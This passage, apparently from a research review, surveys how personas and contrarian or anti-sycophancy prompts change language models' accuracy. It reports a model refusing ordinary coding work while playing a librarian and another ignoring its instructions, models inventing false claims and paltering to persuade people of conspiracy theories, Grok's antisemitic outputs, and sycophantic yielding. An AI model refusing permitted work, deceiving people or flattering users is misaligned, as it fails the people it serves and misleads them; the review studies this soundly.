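The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers ranked the models by how heavily their developers had trained them to follow system prompts, and found that the more heavily trained ones had larger drops in accuracy and larger increases in refusals. Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4 points in the table above, and Llama lost 22.1. But the models differ in many other ways, and Llama's loss includes the suspicious social-science score. The researchers didn't examine activations during recall. They also didn't compare the personas with neutral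 text of the same length, so the results could also mean simply that any long preamble distracts a small model.

### What the same personas improved

The team tested written answers with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and had another model mark each answer out of 10. Long expert personas raised the marks for extraction (pulling specified information out of a text) by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format that suited the judge, not to new facts. These figures are fairly noisy because each category has only ten questions. They also don't hold for every model. On Mistral, matched expert personas lowered the marks in all eight categories, including extraction by 2.7 points. In one example, Mistral correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice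 as 35/36, but when given a mathematician persona, it counted nine rolls that total less than 3, when there is only one.

The gain in refusals looks more reliable. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the long safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the shortest version. The benchmark has only 79 prompts, so the increase is 14 more refusals. Still, average refusal rates across three safety benchmarks rose on Qwen, Mistral and Llama. This is also the least surprising result in the paper, since the persona describes someone whose job is to refuse harmful requests.

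### Switching the persona on only when it helps

If a persona helps with some requests and hurts with others, one could switch it on selectively. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that learns when to do this from the model's own output. Its training has five stages:

1. For each of the 12 personas, the model writes questions that the persona ought to be good at.
2. The model answers each question twice, once with the persona and once without.
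3. The model compares the two answers side by side, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. A small classifier, called the gate, learns to predict from a question whether the persona's answer would win.
5. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the model, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona prompt.

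After training, the gate uses the network's first-layer output for each new question to compute a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at least 0.5, the software turns the adapter on; otherwise, the original model answers.

Stage 3 uses a double comparison because an earlier version failed. In that version, the model marked each answer separately, and Mistral gave higher marks to the answers it wrote as a mathematician 68% of the time. An outside judge marked Mistral's maths answers almost three points lower with that persona than without it. Mistral had been giving higher marks for length and step-by-step formatting.

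PRISM kept Qwen's MMLU score at 71.7% and raised its combined score for knowledge, writing and safety from 71.8 to 73.5 out of 100. It protects factual accuracy mainly by leaving the persona off. Its gate turned the persona adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of safety prompts. On the R1 models, more than 97% of all questions went to the original model. PRISM can therefore provide the benefits of a persona on other tasks, but it doesn't improve the model's recall of facts.

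Hu and colleagues applied PRISM to five small models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters and dating from May 2024 to January 2025. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Experts, names and favourite colours

Expert personas did better in a broader study. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) first reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance, ranging from medical specialists to a coin (for a coin-flipping task). Fifteen of the papers had tested only OpenAI's models, and several had no control without a persona. The study then tested nine open-weights models on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions on facts, logic and mathematics. The models wrote out their answers, and software extracted the final choice or number.

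Every persona was a single line. Some were fixed for the whole task, such as "You are an expert in math". For others, a 27-billion-parameter model read each question and proposed three suitable experts, from broad to niche: for example, an expert in history, in ancient history and in Minoan civilisation. For each persona, the researchers calculated

advantage = accuracy with the persona − accuracy without a persona

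The advantage of expert personas was positive or too small to distinguish from zero in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. Experts tailored to the question never significantly hurt it, and those at the middle level of specialisation improved its results on 37% of tasks. But niche experts hurt Gemma-2-27B on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they helped. Across all the models, tailored experts gave a significant gain at the two more specialised levels, while fixed and broad experts didn't. Each step up in specialisation added about 0.8 percentage points.

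Even that small gain may not come from playing an expert, because a persona that names the exact topic of a question also gives the model a hint about how to answer it. For a task where a passage contradicts real-world facts, one of the researchers' example personas is an expert in using information from passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is more or less the instruction for getting the question right. A fair control would give the model the same hint without the expert persona.

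The more worrying result concerns details that have nothing to do with the task. The researchers told models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours, and then looked at the worst case:

robustness = the lowest advantage among all the names (or all the colours)

Ideally, irrelevant persona attributes such as names and colours would not affect accuracy. In practice, the worst-performing persona changed accuracy significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, mostly by lowering it, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the effect, since one of twelve harmless names will usually look bad by luck. But luck doesn't explain all of it, because names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly on average. Larger models were no more robust. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having it answer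 first and adopt the persona only when revising, improved robustness in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters but generally reduced it in the smaller ones.

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that rudeness seemed to improve accuracy. They put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, and accuracy rose from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." The gap is only two questions out of 50, and ChatGPT had written both the questions and the answer key. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) summarises earlier work in English, Chinese and Japanese, which found that impolite prompts generally lowered accuracy. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) ran a larger test with 570 MMLU questions, seven tones and four models, and the apparent benefit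 of rudeness mostly disappeared. GPT-4o did best with rude prompts (89.0%), but very rude ones (88.2%) did worse than flattery (88.6%), and both Gemini models did best with a neutral tone. No model's accuracy varied by more than three points across tones. Answer length varied much more, by up to 44.3%, though some of the rude prompts also told the model not to add extra text, which would shorten answers in any tone.

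### Why the results differ

Hu's team found that expert personas damage factual accuracy, and Luz de Araujo's team found that they mostly don't. Their experiments differed in nearly every respect:

| | Hu and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual test | MMLU | 27 tasks, including a harder version of MMLU, logic and maths |
| How the model answers | The most probable letter, with nothing written | A written response |
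| Length of persona | About 5 to 150 tokens | One line |
| Comparison | The model's default system prompt | The same prompt without the persona line |
| Models | Mostly 7 to 8 billion parameters | 2 to 72 billion parameters |

Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain why their results differ. Persona length doesn't fully explain it either, because a persona of about five tokens lowered Qwen's score by 3.6 points in Hu's experiment, while Zheng's team found no measurable effect from any one-line role on the same model and exam. Removing Llama's default prompt lowers its score by 4.4 points even without a persona, so the baseline accounts for part of Llama's loss, but it accounts for almost none of Qwen's.

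The mix of tasks presumably matters. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas helped or did no harm in history, but tended to hurt or fail to help in physics and engineering. Hu and colleagues would predict a different pattern, because if personas interfere with recall, history questions should suffer most.

The remaining possible explanation is how the models answered. A model that writes a response can set out the relevant facts before choosing a letter, so a persona's small influence is less likely to determine the answer. This is an inference from the differences between the experiments, and neither team tested it directly. Running the same one-line personas on the same model with both scoring methods would test it with little effort. For now, the results from written answers are the better guide to what a chatbot's user would see.

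### The librarian who wouldn't write code

These experiments all used models well behind the current frontier. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested two much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on programming. They pre-registered the study, committing to their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to search for a flattering result afterwards.

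In place of job titles, the researchers wrote biographies several paragraphs long. Maya is a senior engineer who likes well-structured code, Ron is a minimalist from small startups, and Linnea is a research librarian. Each model attempted 12 programming tasks five times under each biography and under a neutral prompt, for 480 responses in total. Correctness is the average share of automated tests that the code passed:

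| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Linnea, librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Neither engineer persona improved on the neutral prompt, but both models were already passing almost every test, so the study had little chance of detecting an improvement. The personas mainly changed the style of the code. For example, Opus wrote 30% less text as Ron, although Ron's biography says his code is usually shorter than his teammates'.

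The Linnea persona was meant to control for prompt length. Her biography doesn't mention code or declining work. But as Linnea, Opus added a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer" to 55 of its 60 responses, and in 12 of them it wrote no code. GPT-5.5, given the same biography, never added a disclaimer and always wrote the program.

The pre-registered analysis found that the effect of the personas on correctness depended on the model, but this result didn't hold under a stricter check that accounted for the small number of tasks (12). The researchers also decided to count disclaimers and refusals only after seeing them. A difference of 55 to zero is unlikely to be an accident of counting, but it comes from one non-engineering character and two models, so it is weak evidence of how either model would play a plumber or a judge.

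Most of Linnea's low score comes from the refusals. A response without code scores zero, so if 12 of the 60 responses scored zero, the other 48 must have averaged about 0.84, not far below Opus's 0.92 with no persona. A refusal and a broken program count the same in the table, but a user would notice a refusal immediately and might not notice a broken program until it failed. An accuracy score for any persona is therefore hard to interpret without a separate count of refusals.

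## Factual accuracy when the model is told to reject the accepted view

Telling a model to reject the accepted view should usually lower its accuracy, because where that view is right, the model can't both follow the instruction and answer correctly. A persona such as a physician or a librarian doesn't create this conflict. Accuracy can rise only if the instruction corrects more wrong answers than it introduces.

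### The break-even point

Let a be the model's accuracy under a neutral prompt. Suppose a contrarian prompt makes the model lose a share f of the answers it had right, and repair a share g of the answers it had wrong. Its new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that become right. Subtracting a leaves a change of (1 − a)g − af, which is positive only if

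g / f > a / (1 − a)

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the prompt makes 10% of those answers wrong, the model must correct 90 of its 100 original errors to match its original accuracy. A model that starts with 500 correct answers and loses 10% of them must correct only 50 of its 500 original errors.

| Accuracy under a neutral prompt | g/f needed to break even | Largest f that can break even |
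|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 11.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

The last column assumes that the prompt corrects every wrong answer. This is generous because a model that abandons a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one, whereas abandoning a right answer is always a loss. So g = r × q, where r is the share of wrong answers that the model abandons and q is the chance that the replacement is correct.

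On a four-option question, a model that drops its first choice and picks at random among the other three has a one-in-three chance of correcting a wrong answer (q = 1/3). If the model starts at 90% accuracy, its score falls when the prompt changes more than 3.7% of its right answers, even if the prompt also changes all of its wrong ones.

If the prompt disturbs right and wrong answers at the same rate, so that r = f, the condition becomes q > a/(1 − a). With q = 1/3, this holds only when a is below 25%, which is the score expected from blind guessing. The same result holds for any number of options: indiscriminate opposition with a random replacement helps only a model that is already doing worse than chance. (With two options, opposing every answer simply swaps a for 1 − a, which is roughly what happened to Gemma under the "opposite day" prompt.)

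A contrarian prompt can therefore raise accuracy if the model usually gets that kind of question wrong, or if it changes its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. The relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy on the questions being asked, because a model that scores 90% on a broad exam could still score below chance on a narrow set of trick questions.

### Questions that people get wrong

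*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a well-known set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the web, where people repeat misconceptions, and its largest version answered that a smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. On a multiple-choice version of the test, most models scored below chance, so rejecting the accepted view indiscriminately ought to help there.

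GPT-3 wasn't a chat model, so the researchers put their prompts directly in front of the question. The default prompt was a handful of trivia questions with correct answers. The "helpful" prompt introduced a Professor Smith, who was told to research each answer, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt contained no instructions, only three sample answers from a believer in conspiracy theories and energy healing. Both the helpful and harmful prompts go against something many people believe, since the professor avoids popular myths and the conspiracy theorist rejects official accounts.

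The researchers marked the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them:

| Text before the question | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Trivia questions (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but "I have no comment" counts as true on this test. Answers that were true but uninformative rose from 2.2% to 36.7%, which accounts for almost all of the gain. The share that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 points, and GPT-3 did slightly better on that measure with no prompt. So the professor persona mostly made the model abstain, as the prompt instructed. A human participant with internet access gave true and informative answers to 87% of a sample of the questions.

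Under the harmful prompt, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 18.2% to 10.9%. We can't calculate f and g separately from these totals, but f must be at least 40%. In other words, the prompt lost at least 40% of the useful right answers, and more if it repaired any others. When the researchers asked which conditions aspartame causes, GPT-3 in the role of a conspiracy theorist listed cancer, diabetes, autism and half a dozen others, although none of the three sample answers had mentioned food.

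GPT-3 answered four out of five of these questions wrong, so a contrarian prompt could have corrected many answers, but accuracy still fell. This is probably because a model that rejects a wrong answer rarely gives the right one instead. An open question has many false answers, and a conspiracy theorist's objection to the official account steers the model toward some of them.

The default prompt's score is artificially low because the researchers removed questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly under that prompt. This gives every other prompt a small advantage. But the prompts rank in the same order on the 380 questions that never went through that filter, where the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 for the helpful prompt, 0.28 for the default and 0.16 for the harmful one.

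These results are mainly of historical interest, since they describe a model without the post-training that produces an Assistant. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report on newer models from 2021 and 2022, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. The newer models did considerably better but still fell well short of the human participant, and among the largest models, performance began to improve with size again. Anthropic's model is the most relevant here. Anthropic wrote a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. Without that training, its larger versions also did worse than its smaller ones.

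Developers now train models to answer by default much as they would if told to act as a professor. This training raises accuracy on questions about popular misconceptions, so a contrarian prompt can correct fewer wrong answers and can make more right answers wrong.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Post-training hasn't made models reliably refuse to argue for falsehoods. In the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 American adults rated their belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a model argued for or against it. All the initial ratings were between 25 and 75.

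The researchers' fact-checking system classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a model that argues for one of them against the accepted view is wrong at least nine times in ten.

The experiments don't use a fixed set of questions, so they can't give an accuracy score in the usual sense. The researchers instead extracted the checkable claims that supported the model's assigned side. The fact-checking system rated each from 0 to 100, and any claim below 40 counted as false. When the assignment was to argue for the theory, the results were:

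| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in participants' belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Every prompt in the table explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the row where it was told to be accurate. The prompts for arguing against the theories contained the same permission, yet standard GPT-4o made false claims only about a fifth as often when it argued against a theory as when it argued for one. The permission therefore doesn't fully explain the false claims, and the conclusion the model had to defend also mattered a great deal. There is plenty of true evidence against a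 false theory, so a model arguing against one has little need to invent any.

In the experiment with the accuracy instruction, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and also added a rule that the model "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". The fall in false claims is the combined effect of both changes, and removing the permission alone might have achieved part of it. The researchers also didn't pre-register that experiment separately, or the analysis of claims in any of the first three experiments.

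With this instruction, the model didn't really argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. A review of 60 of these found that it often started to present the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations, the model did argue for the theory and was 64% as persuasive as standard GPT-4o. The instruction made no detectable difference to how well the model argued against theories.

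A model can persuade people of something false with mostly true claims by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out the context that explains them, or placing two true statements side by side so that they imply a false third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, an existing term for misleading people with true statements. In conversations with standard GPT-4o, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter with the most accurate claims. Checking a long contrarian answer one claim at a time can therefore produce a good accuracy score when the answer as a whole is wrong.

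Three of the four newer models made false claims far more often than GPT-4o. Some false claims are unavoidable, because a model told to argue that the moon landing was faked will presumably say that it was, and the count includes such statements. The comparison is also imperfect because the newer models wrote about twice as much and the experiments recruited their participants separately. But the differences are large, and they don't support the hope that more capable models will be more truthful in this role.

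GPT-5.2, the exception, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to argue for it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Its 3.6% rate of false claims therefore measures its behavior when it mostly disobeys the prompt. The librarian persona that wouldn't write code raised the same difficulty. Costello and colleagues take GPT-5.2 as proof that a powerful model can have such a constraint, and the other three models as proof that safeguards don't produce it by default. The experiment doesn't identify what in GPT-5.2's training was responsible.

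Some companies have given similar instructions to models the public uses. According to 404 Media, the instructions for one of Grok's personas told it to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. People who use that persona don't get the second conversation that Costello's participants had, in which another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, that conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its initial level.

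### Agreement on a questionnaire

A model can also express conspiratorial attitudes without making any factual error. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) asked four open-weights models to rate 126 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The statements came from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiratorial thinking. The researchers grouped them into five themes, including mistrust of science and the idea that nothing happens by coincidence.

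With no persona, the models agreed moderately that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8 on average) and leaned against believing in UFOs and aliens (2.2). The researchers then added a "Beliefs" field containing statements from one theme to the system prompt, and tested the models on statements from every theme. Average agreement rose above 4.5 on all five themes. Agreement with two sets of control statements, one of oddball questions and one about open-mindedness, hardly changed. As with Gemma after the chakra conversation, the change was mostly confined to one subject.

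The prompts asked the model to predict how a person would respond, and someone who holds the listed beliefs would probably agree with the statements. Agreement of 4.5 out of 5 is therefore probably a good prediction rather than a sign of a high error rate. Many of the statements also aren't false. One reads "politicians usually do not tell us the true motives for their decisions", and the models' average of 3.9 was slightly below the 4.05 that an earlier study found among people. Corso and colleagues regard adopting a supplied set of beliefs as ordinary instruction-following, but they worry that the models did so without the refusals that more overtly toxic requests, such as racist ones, usually provoke.

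Personas built from the age, sex, race, wealth and politics of real survey participants, with no beliefs supplied, pulled the ratings toward the neutral 3. This raised agreement with conspiracy themes that the models had rejected. Older personas got higher ratings than younger ones. Earlier research on people found either more conspiracy belief among the young or no effect of age, so the models probably made a factual error about who believes in conspiracies. This doesn't show whether a model would get the moon landing wrong.

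### Grok in July 2025

xAI has tried something closer to a mild contrarian prompt on a chatbot with a very large audience. In about May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), an update to Grok's system prompt warned it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the prompt again. PolitiFact quotes the new lines, which told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune adds the condition that such claims had to be substantiated.

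Days later, Grok posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a code update rather than the line about political incorrectness. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that the update, made on the night of 7 July, added a set of deprecated instructions to the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours.

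xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes "multiple ablations", meaning tests in which engineers change or remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes. The company blamed three instructions:

- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
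- to reply just like a human, keep things engaging, and not repeat what the post already contained.

The first of these sounds much like the line from the 4 July weekend but is a different text. Willison points out that it doesn't appear in the system prompt history xAI had published. Anyone who studied Grok through its public prompts would therefore have been studying prompts that differed from the one in use.

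According to The Decoder, the deprecated instructions also told Grok to avoid blindly following mainstream opinion or the media. That instruction most resembles "question the accepted view", and it isn't among the three that xAI blamed. If the ablations were sound, telling the model to be sceptical did less damage than telling it to match the tone of whatever it was replying to. This is weak evidence because xAI's statement gave no error rates and the company had an incentive to blame a few lines of text rather than its model.

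The explanation about tone is at least plausible. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) asked six models to make passages sound journalistic, without telling them to be contrarian. The models reproduced the rhetoric of conspiracy theories more readily than they repeated other misinformation that fact-checkers had already addressed. A model told to reflect an extremist post could go wrong in much the same way.

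The incident isn't a measurement of accuracy, because nobody asked Grok a fixed set of questions with and without the three lines. The famous replies were the worst of an unknown total, and many were offensive remarks that a fact-checker couldn't mark true or false.

The New York Times compared Grok's answers under different versions of its instructions, according to The Decoder. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the political right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, while answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. This is decent evidence that short changes to a prompt can shift what a chatbot tells its users. But the test measured political lean, and a shift in either direction can make an answer more or less accurate.

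xAI kept adjusting the wording afterwards. The permission to be politically incorrect disappeared from Grok 3's prompt but remained in Grok 4's, The Decoder reports, for statements with good support. After users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI added a line saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", as Willison noted. Each of these is a slightly different instruction about whom to trust, and the public record of them contains no comparison of how many facts Grok got right under each.

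### Prompts that only ask for doubt

An initial literature search found no controlled test of how a mild prompt, such as "question the mainstream view", affects factual accuracy, though one may well exist.

Results from flat-earther and conspiracy-theorist personas can't fill the gap, because those prompts are designed to push f close to 1 on the subject of the false belief, and they leave g close to zero. A model told only to question the accepted view can find nothing wrong with it and give the same answer as before. Both f and g might then be very small, and the prompt might change little except the number of hedges. The prompt could also seriously harm accuracy if the model treats the request for doubt as a hint that the usual answer is wrong.

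The closest thing to a test of telling a model to reject the accepted view is the TruthfulQA prompt that cast GPT-3 as a professor who avoids common myths. However, that prompt called for doubt about popular beliefs rather than specialists' views. It also included the instruction to abstain, which accounts for most of its effect, and results from GPT-3 are a poor guide to current models.

A proper, inexpensive experiment would put the same questions to the same model under a neutral prompt, a mild contrarian prompt, and a third prompt that asks only for care, such as "check your answer before replying". Without the third prompt, a gain from rechecking the question would be mistaken for a gain from opposition. The experimenter would then sort the answers by how they changed between prompts: right to wrong, wrong to right, wrong to a different wrong answer, or anything to an abstention. These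 counts give f, g, r and q directly, whereas an overall accuracy score would stay the same if a prompt spoiled and corrected equal numbers of answers.

Testing whether an instruction to reject the accepted view improves accuracy requires many questions. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly without the instruction, only 100 wrong answers are available to estimate g, the share of wrong answers that the instruction corrects. If the true value of g is 20%, the estimate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points in either direction. The instruction improves accuracy only if g is more than nine times f, the share of right answers it makes wrong. When f is small, an error of that size in g is enough to hide whether the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

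Lin and colleagues based their answer key on Wikipedia and similar sources, and most factual tests do something comparable. This is reasonable, but it means a model can't score a point for being right when the experts are wrong. A key based on medical opinion in 1850 would have marked "contaminated water" as the wrong cause of cholera. To test whether a contrarian prompt ever helps in such cases, researchers would need questions on which specialists changed their minds after the model's training data ended, and would have to mark the answers by the newer view.

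## What happens when the model is told to disagree with users or other models

A prompt can also tell a model to disagree with whoever is speaking, rather than with an accepted view. Developers mostly want this to reduce sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) explain in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that people give higher ratings to replies that affirm them, so training on those ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. Developers can train or tell the model to keep its answer when a user disagrees, but a model that does this regardless of who is right will also keep its wrong answers.

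### Four outcomes to count

Suppose a model has answered the cholera question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." The model may abandon a right answer ("contaminated water"), correct a wrong one ("foul air"), or keep its answer in either case. A test that counts only the abandoned right answers gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers, even wrong ones.

An instruction to dispute whatever the user says applies even when the model's knowledge supports the user, so sycophancy researchers mostly use milder treatments intended to make the model evaluate claims independently.

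### Resisting pressure and ignoring evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish two ways of changing an answer. In "unsupported yielding", the model drops a right answer because the user objects without giving a reason. In "rational updating", it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Their test has two turns. The model first answers a question with no pressure. If it was right, the user then suggests a particular wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the next message is a reference note that supports the right answer. This gives two rates:

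yielding rate = right answers abandoned under pressure / answers that were right at first

updating rate = wrong answers corrected by evidence / answers that were wrong at first

The experiments used four open-weights models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Before any treatment, Llama-3.1-8B had an average yielding rate of 70.5% and an updating rate of 60.7%. Qwen3-8B yielded much less (17.1%) but updated nearly as often (53.7%). When the same note was phrased as the user's own opinion ("I think ..."), updating fell to 53.9% for Llama and 40.0% for Qwen, so the models responded to the note's apparent source as well as its content.

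The researchers then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, it also reduced at least one of the two measures of updating (with the note presented neutrally, or as the user's opinion). Some of these losses were only a point or two, but others were large. On a fact-checking set, Llama-3.1's yielding rate fell by 32.9 points and its updating rate by 53.7. Less yielding did not always mean less updating, however. On questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training cut Llama's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by 9.6. Training models both to resist pressure and to update still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. Qwen3, which yielded least before training, yielded more on all four question sets after training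 to resist pressure.

To look for a cause inside the models, Ma and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads (components that carry information between tokens). A component scores highly if its response to the second message shifts the balance between the right answer and the wrong one:

score = average of (activation with the message − activation without it) × ∂m/∂v

Here v is the component's activation, m is log(P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)), and the derivative estimates how much m changes when v changes slightly. On TruthfulQA, the top 50 neurons for yielding to pressure and the top 50 for updating on evidence shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. The two top-50 lists of attention heads shared 26 to 35. The average shift in activations under pressure pointed in a similar direction to the average shift under evidence, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6.

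I'd be careful with that last figure.

 

Both shifts are measured from the same conversation without a second message, so part of their similarity may come from the presence of a second message, regardless of its content. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, got a similarity of 0.785 from a related measurement but withdrew the result because shuffled labels produced values of 0.6 to 0.9. The same doubt applies less strongly to the overlap in neurons and heads, because the score counts only changes that affect the answer.

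Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two directions by subtracting from each the part that lay along the other, then pushed the model's activations along what remained. They called a setting selective if yielding didn't rise and both measures of updating improved. Separating the directions raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, although Llama-3.1 went from two to one. On Gemma, the best setting used the original directions, and it cut yielding by 10.3 points while raising the two updating measures by 6.2 and 9.9.

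### When the instruction is only a prompt

Shapira and colleagues tested system prompts, a lighter intervention than training or steering, on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions that conflicted with the model's own answer, and attributed it either to the user or to a reliable source such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The suggestion was right in half the cases.

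With no special prompt, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. Opus also followed suggestions from a reliable source far less often (27%, against 98% for Sonnet), so its lower rate with users doesn't show that it is the better model. Opus may simply have been more confident in its answers. But the researchers also tested each model with and without system prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The prompts made the models less likely to follow reliable sources as well as users, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 across the four models).

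Shapira and colleagues therefore doubt that this kind of sycophancy is mainly an attempt to please. In a further test, they told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief shifted the answers about as much as when the user would see them. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than the user's. On this view, a model treats the user's remark as evidence but gives it too much weight, so a prompt that reduces the user's influence tends to reduce the influence of other evidence too.

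An experiment on two smaller open-weights models supports this more directly than similar directions do. The researchers used examples of sycophancy to pick 1,000 weights, out of billions, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general performance barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples about reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. When they repeated it with new examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% were the same, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but not all.

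### Refusing a user who is right

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested over-correction on 1,000 cases in which a model had first answered wrongly. The user then offered the right answer and added, "I am not sure". Three 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. When prompted to think step by step instead of being fine-tuned, the models accepted 60.9% to 75.2%.

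The step-by-step prompt made the models receptive to whatever the user said, so it isn't a solution. When a user challenged right answers, LLaMA2's accuracy fell from 12.4% without the prompt to 8.1% with it. Asking the models to review their previous answer did little better, and it lowered Mistral's accuracy under these challenges from 18.3% to 10.4%.

Beigi's team had more success with SMART, a training method that rewards each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the right answer. Models trained this way accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of the valid corrections, and their accuracy under challenge rose to between 50.2% and 59.6%. The trade-off may depend on the method used, although these models are old and small.

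It isn't clear that a model should accept a hesitant suggestion with no evidence behind it, since the model can't distinguish an unsure user who is right from one who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be correct. A model's acceptance rate for right suggestions is most useful alongside its acceptance rate for wrong suggestions worded the same way.

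### Retreating into uncertainty

A model can also answer that it is unsure instead of agreeing or contradicting. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these abstentions separately in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They put 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese web searches to Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, each with reasoning on and off. The models could reply only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain".

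One prompt stated no belief. Others added that the user thought the answer was yes, or no. The anti-sycophancy versions kept the user's belief but told the model not to accommodate it unless the proposition was factually true. The share of correct answers was:

| Model | No belief stated | User wrong: without → with instruction | User right: without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning off | 53.3% | 51.7% → 54.4% | 57.0% → 55.9% |
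| Qwen, reasoning on | 61.3% | 56.1% → 63.3% | 71.0% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning off | 51.5% | 47.4% → 47.3% | 48.1% → 44.8% |
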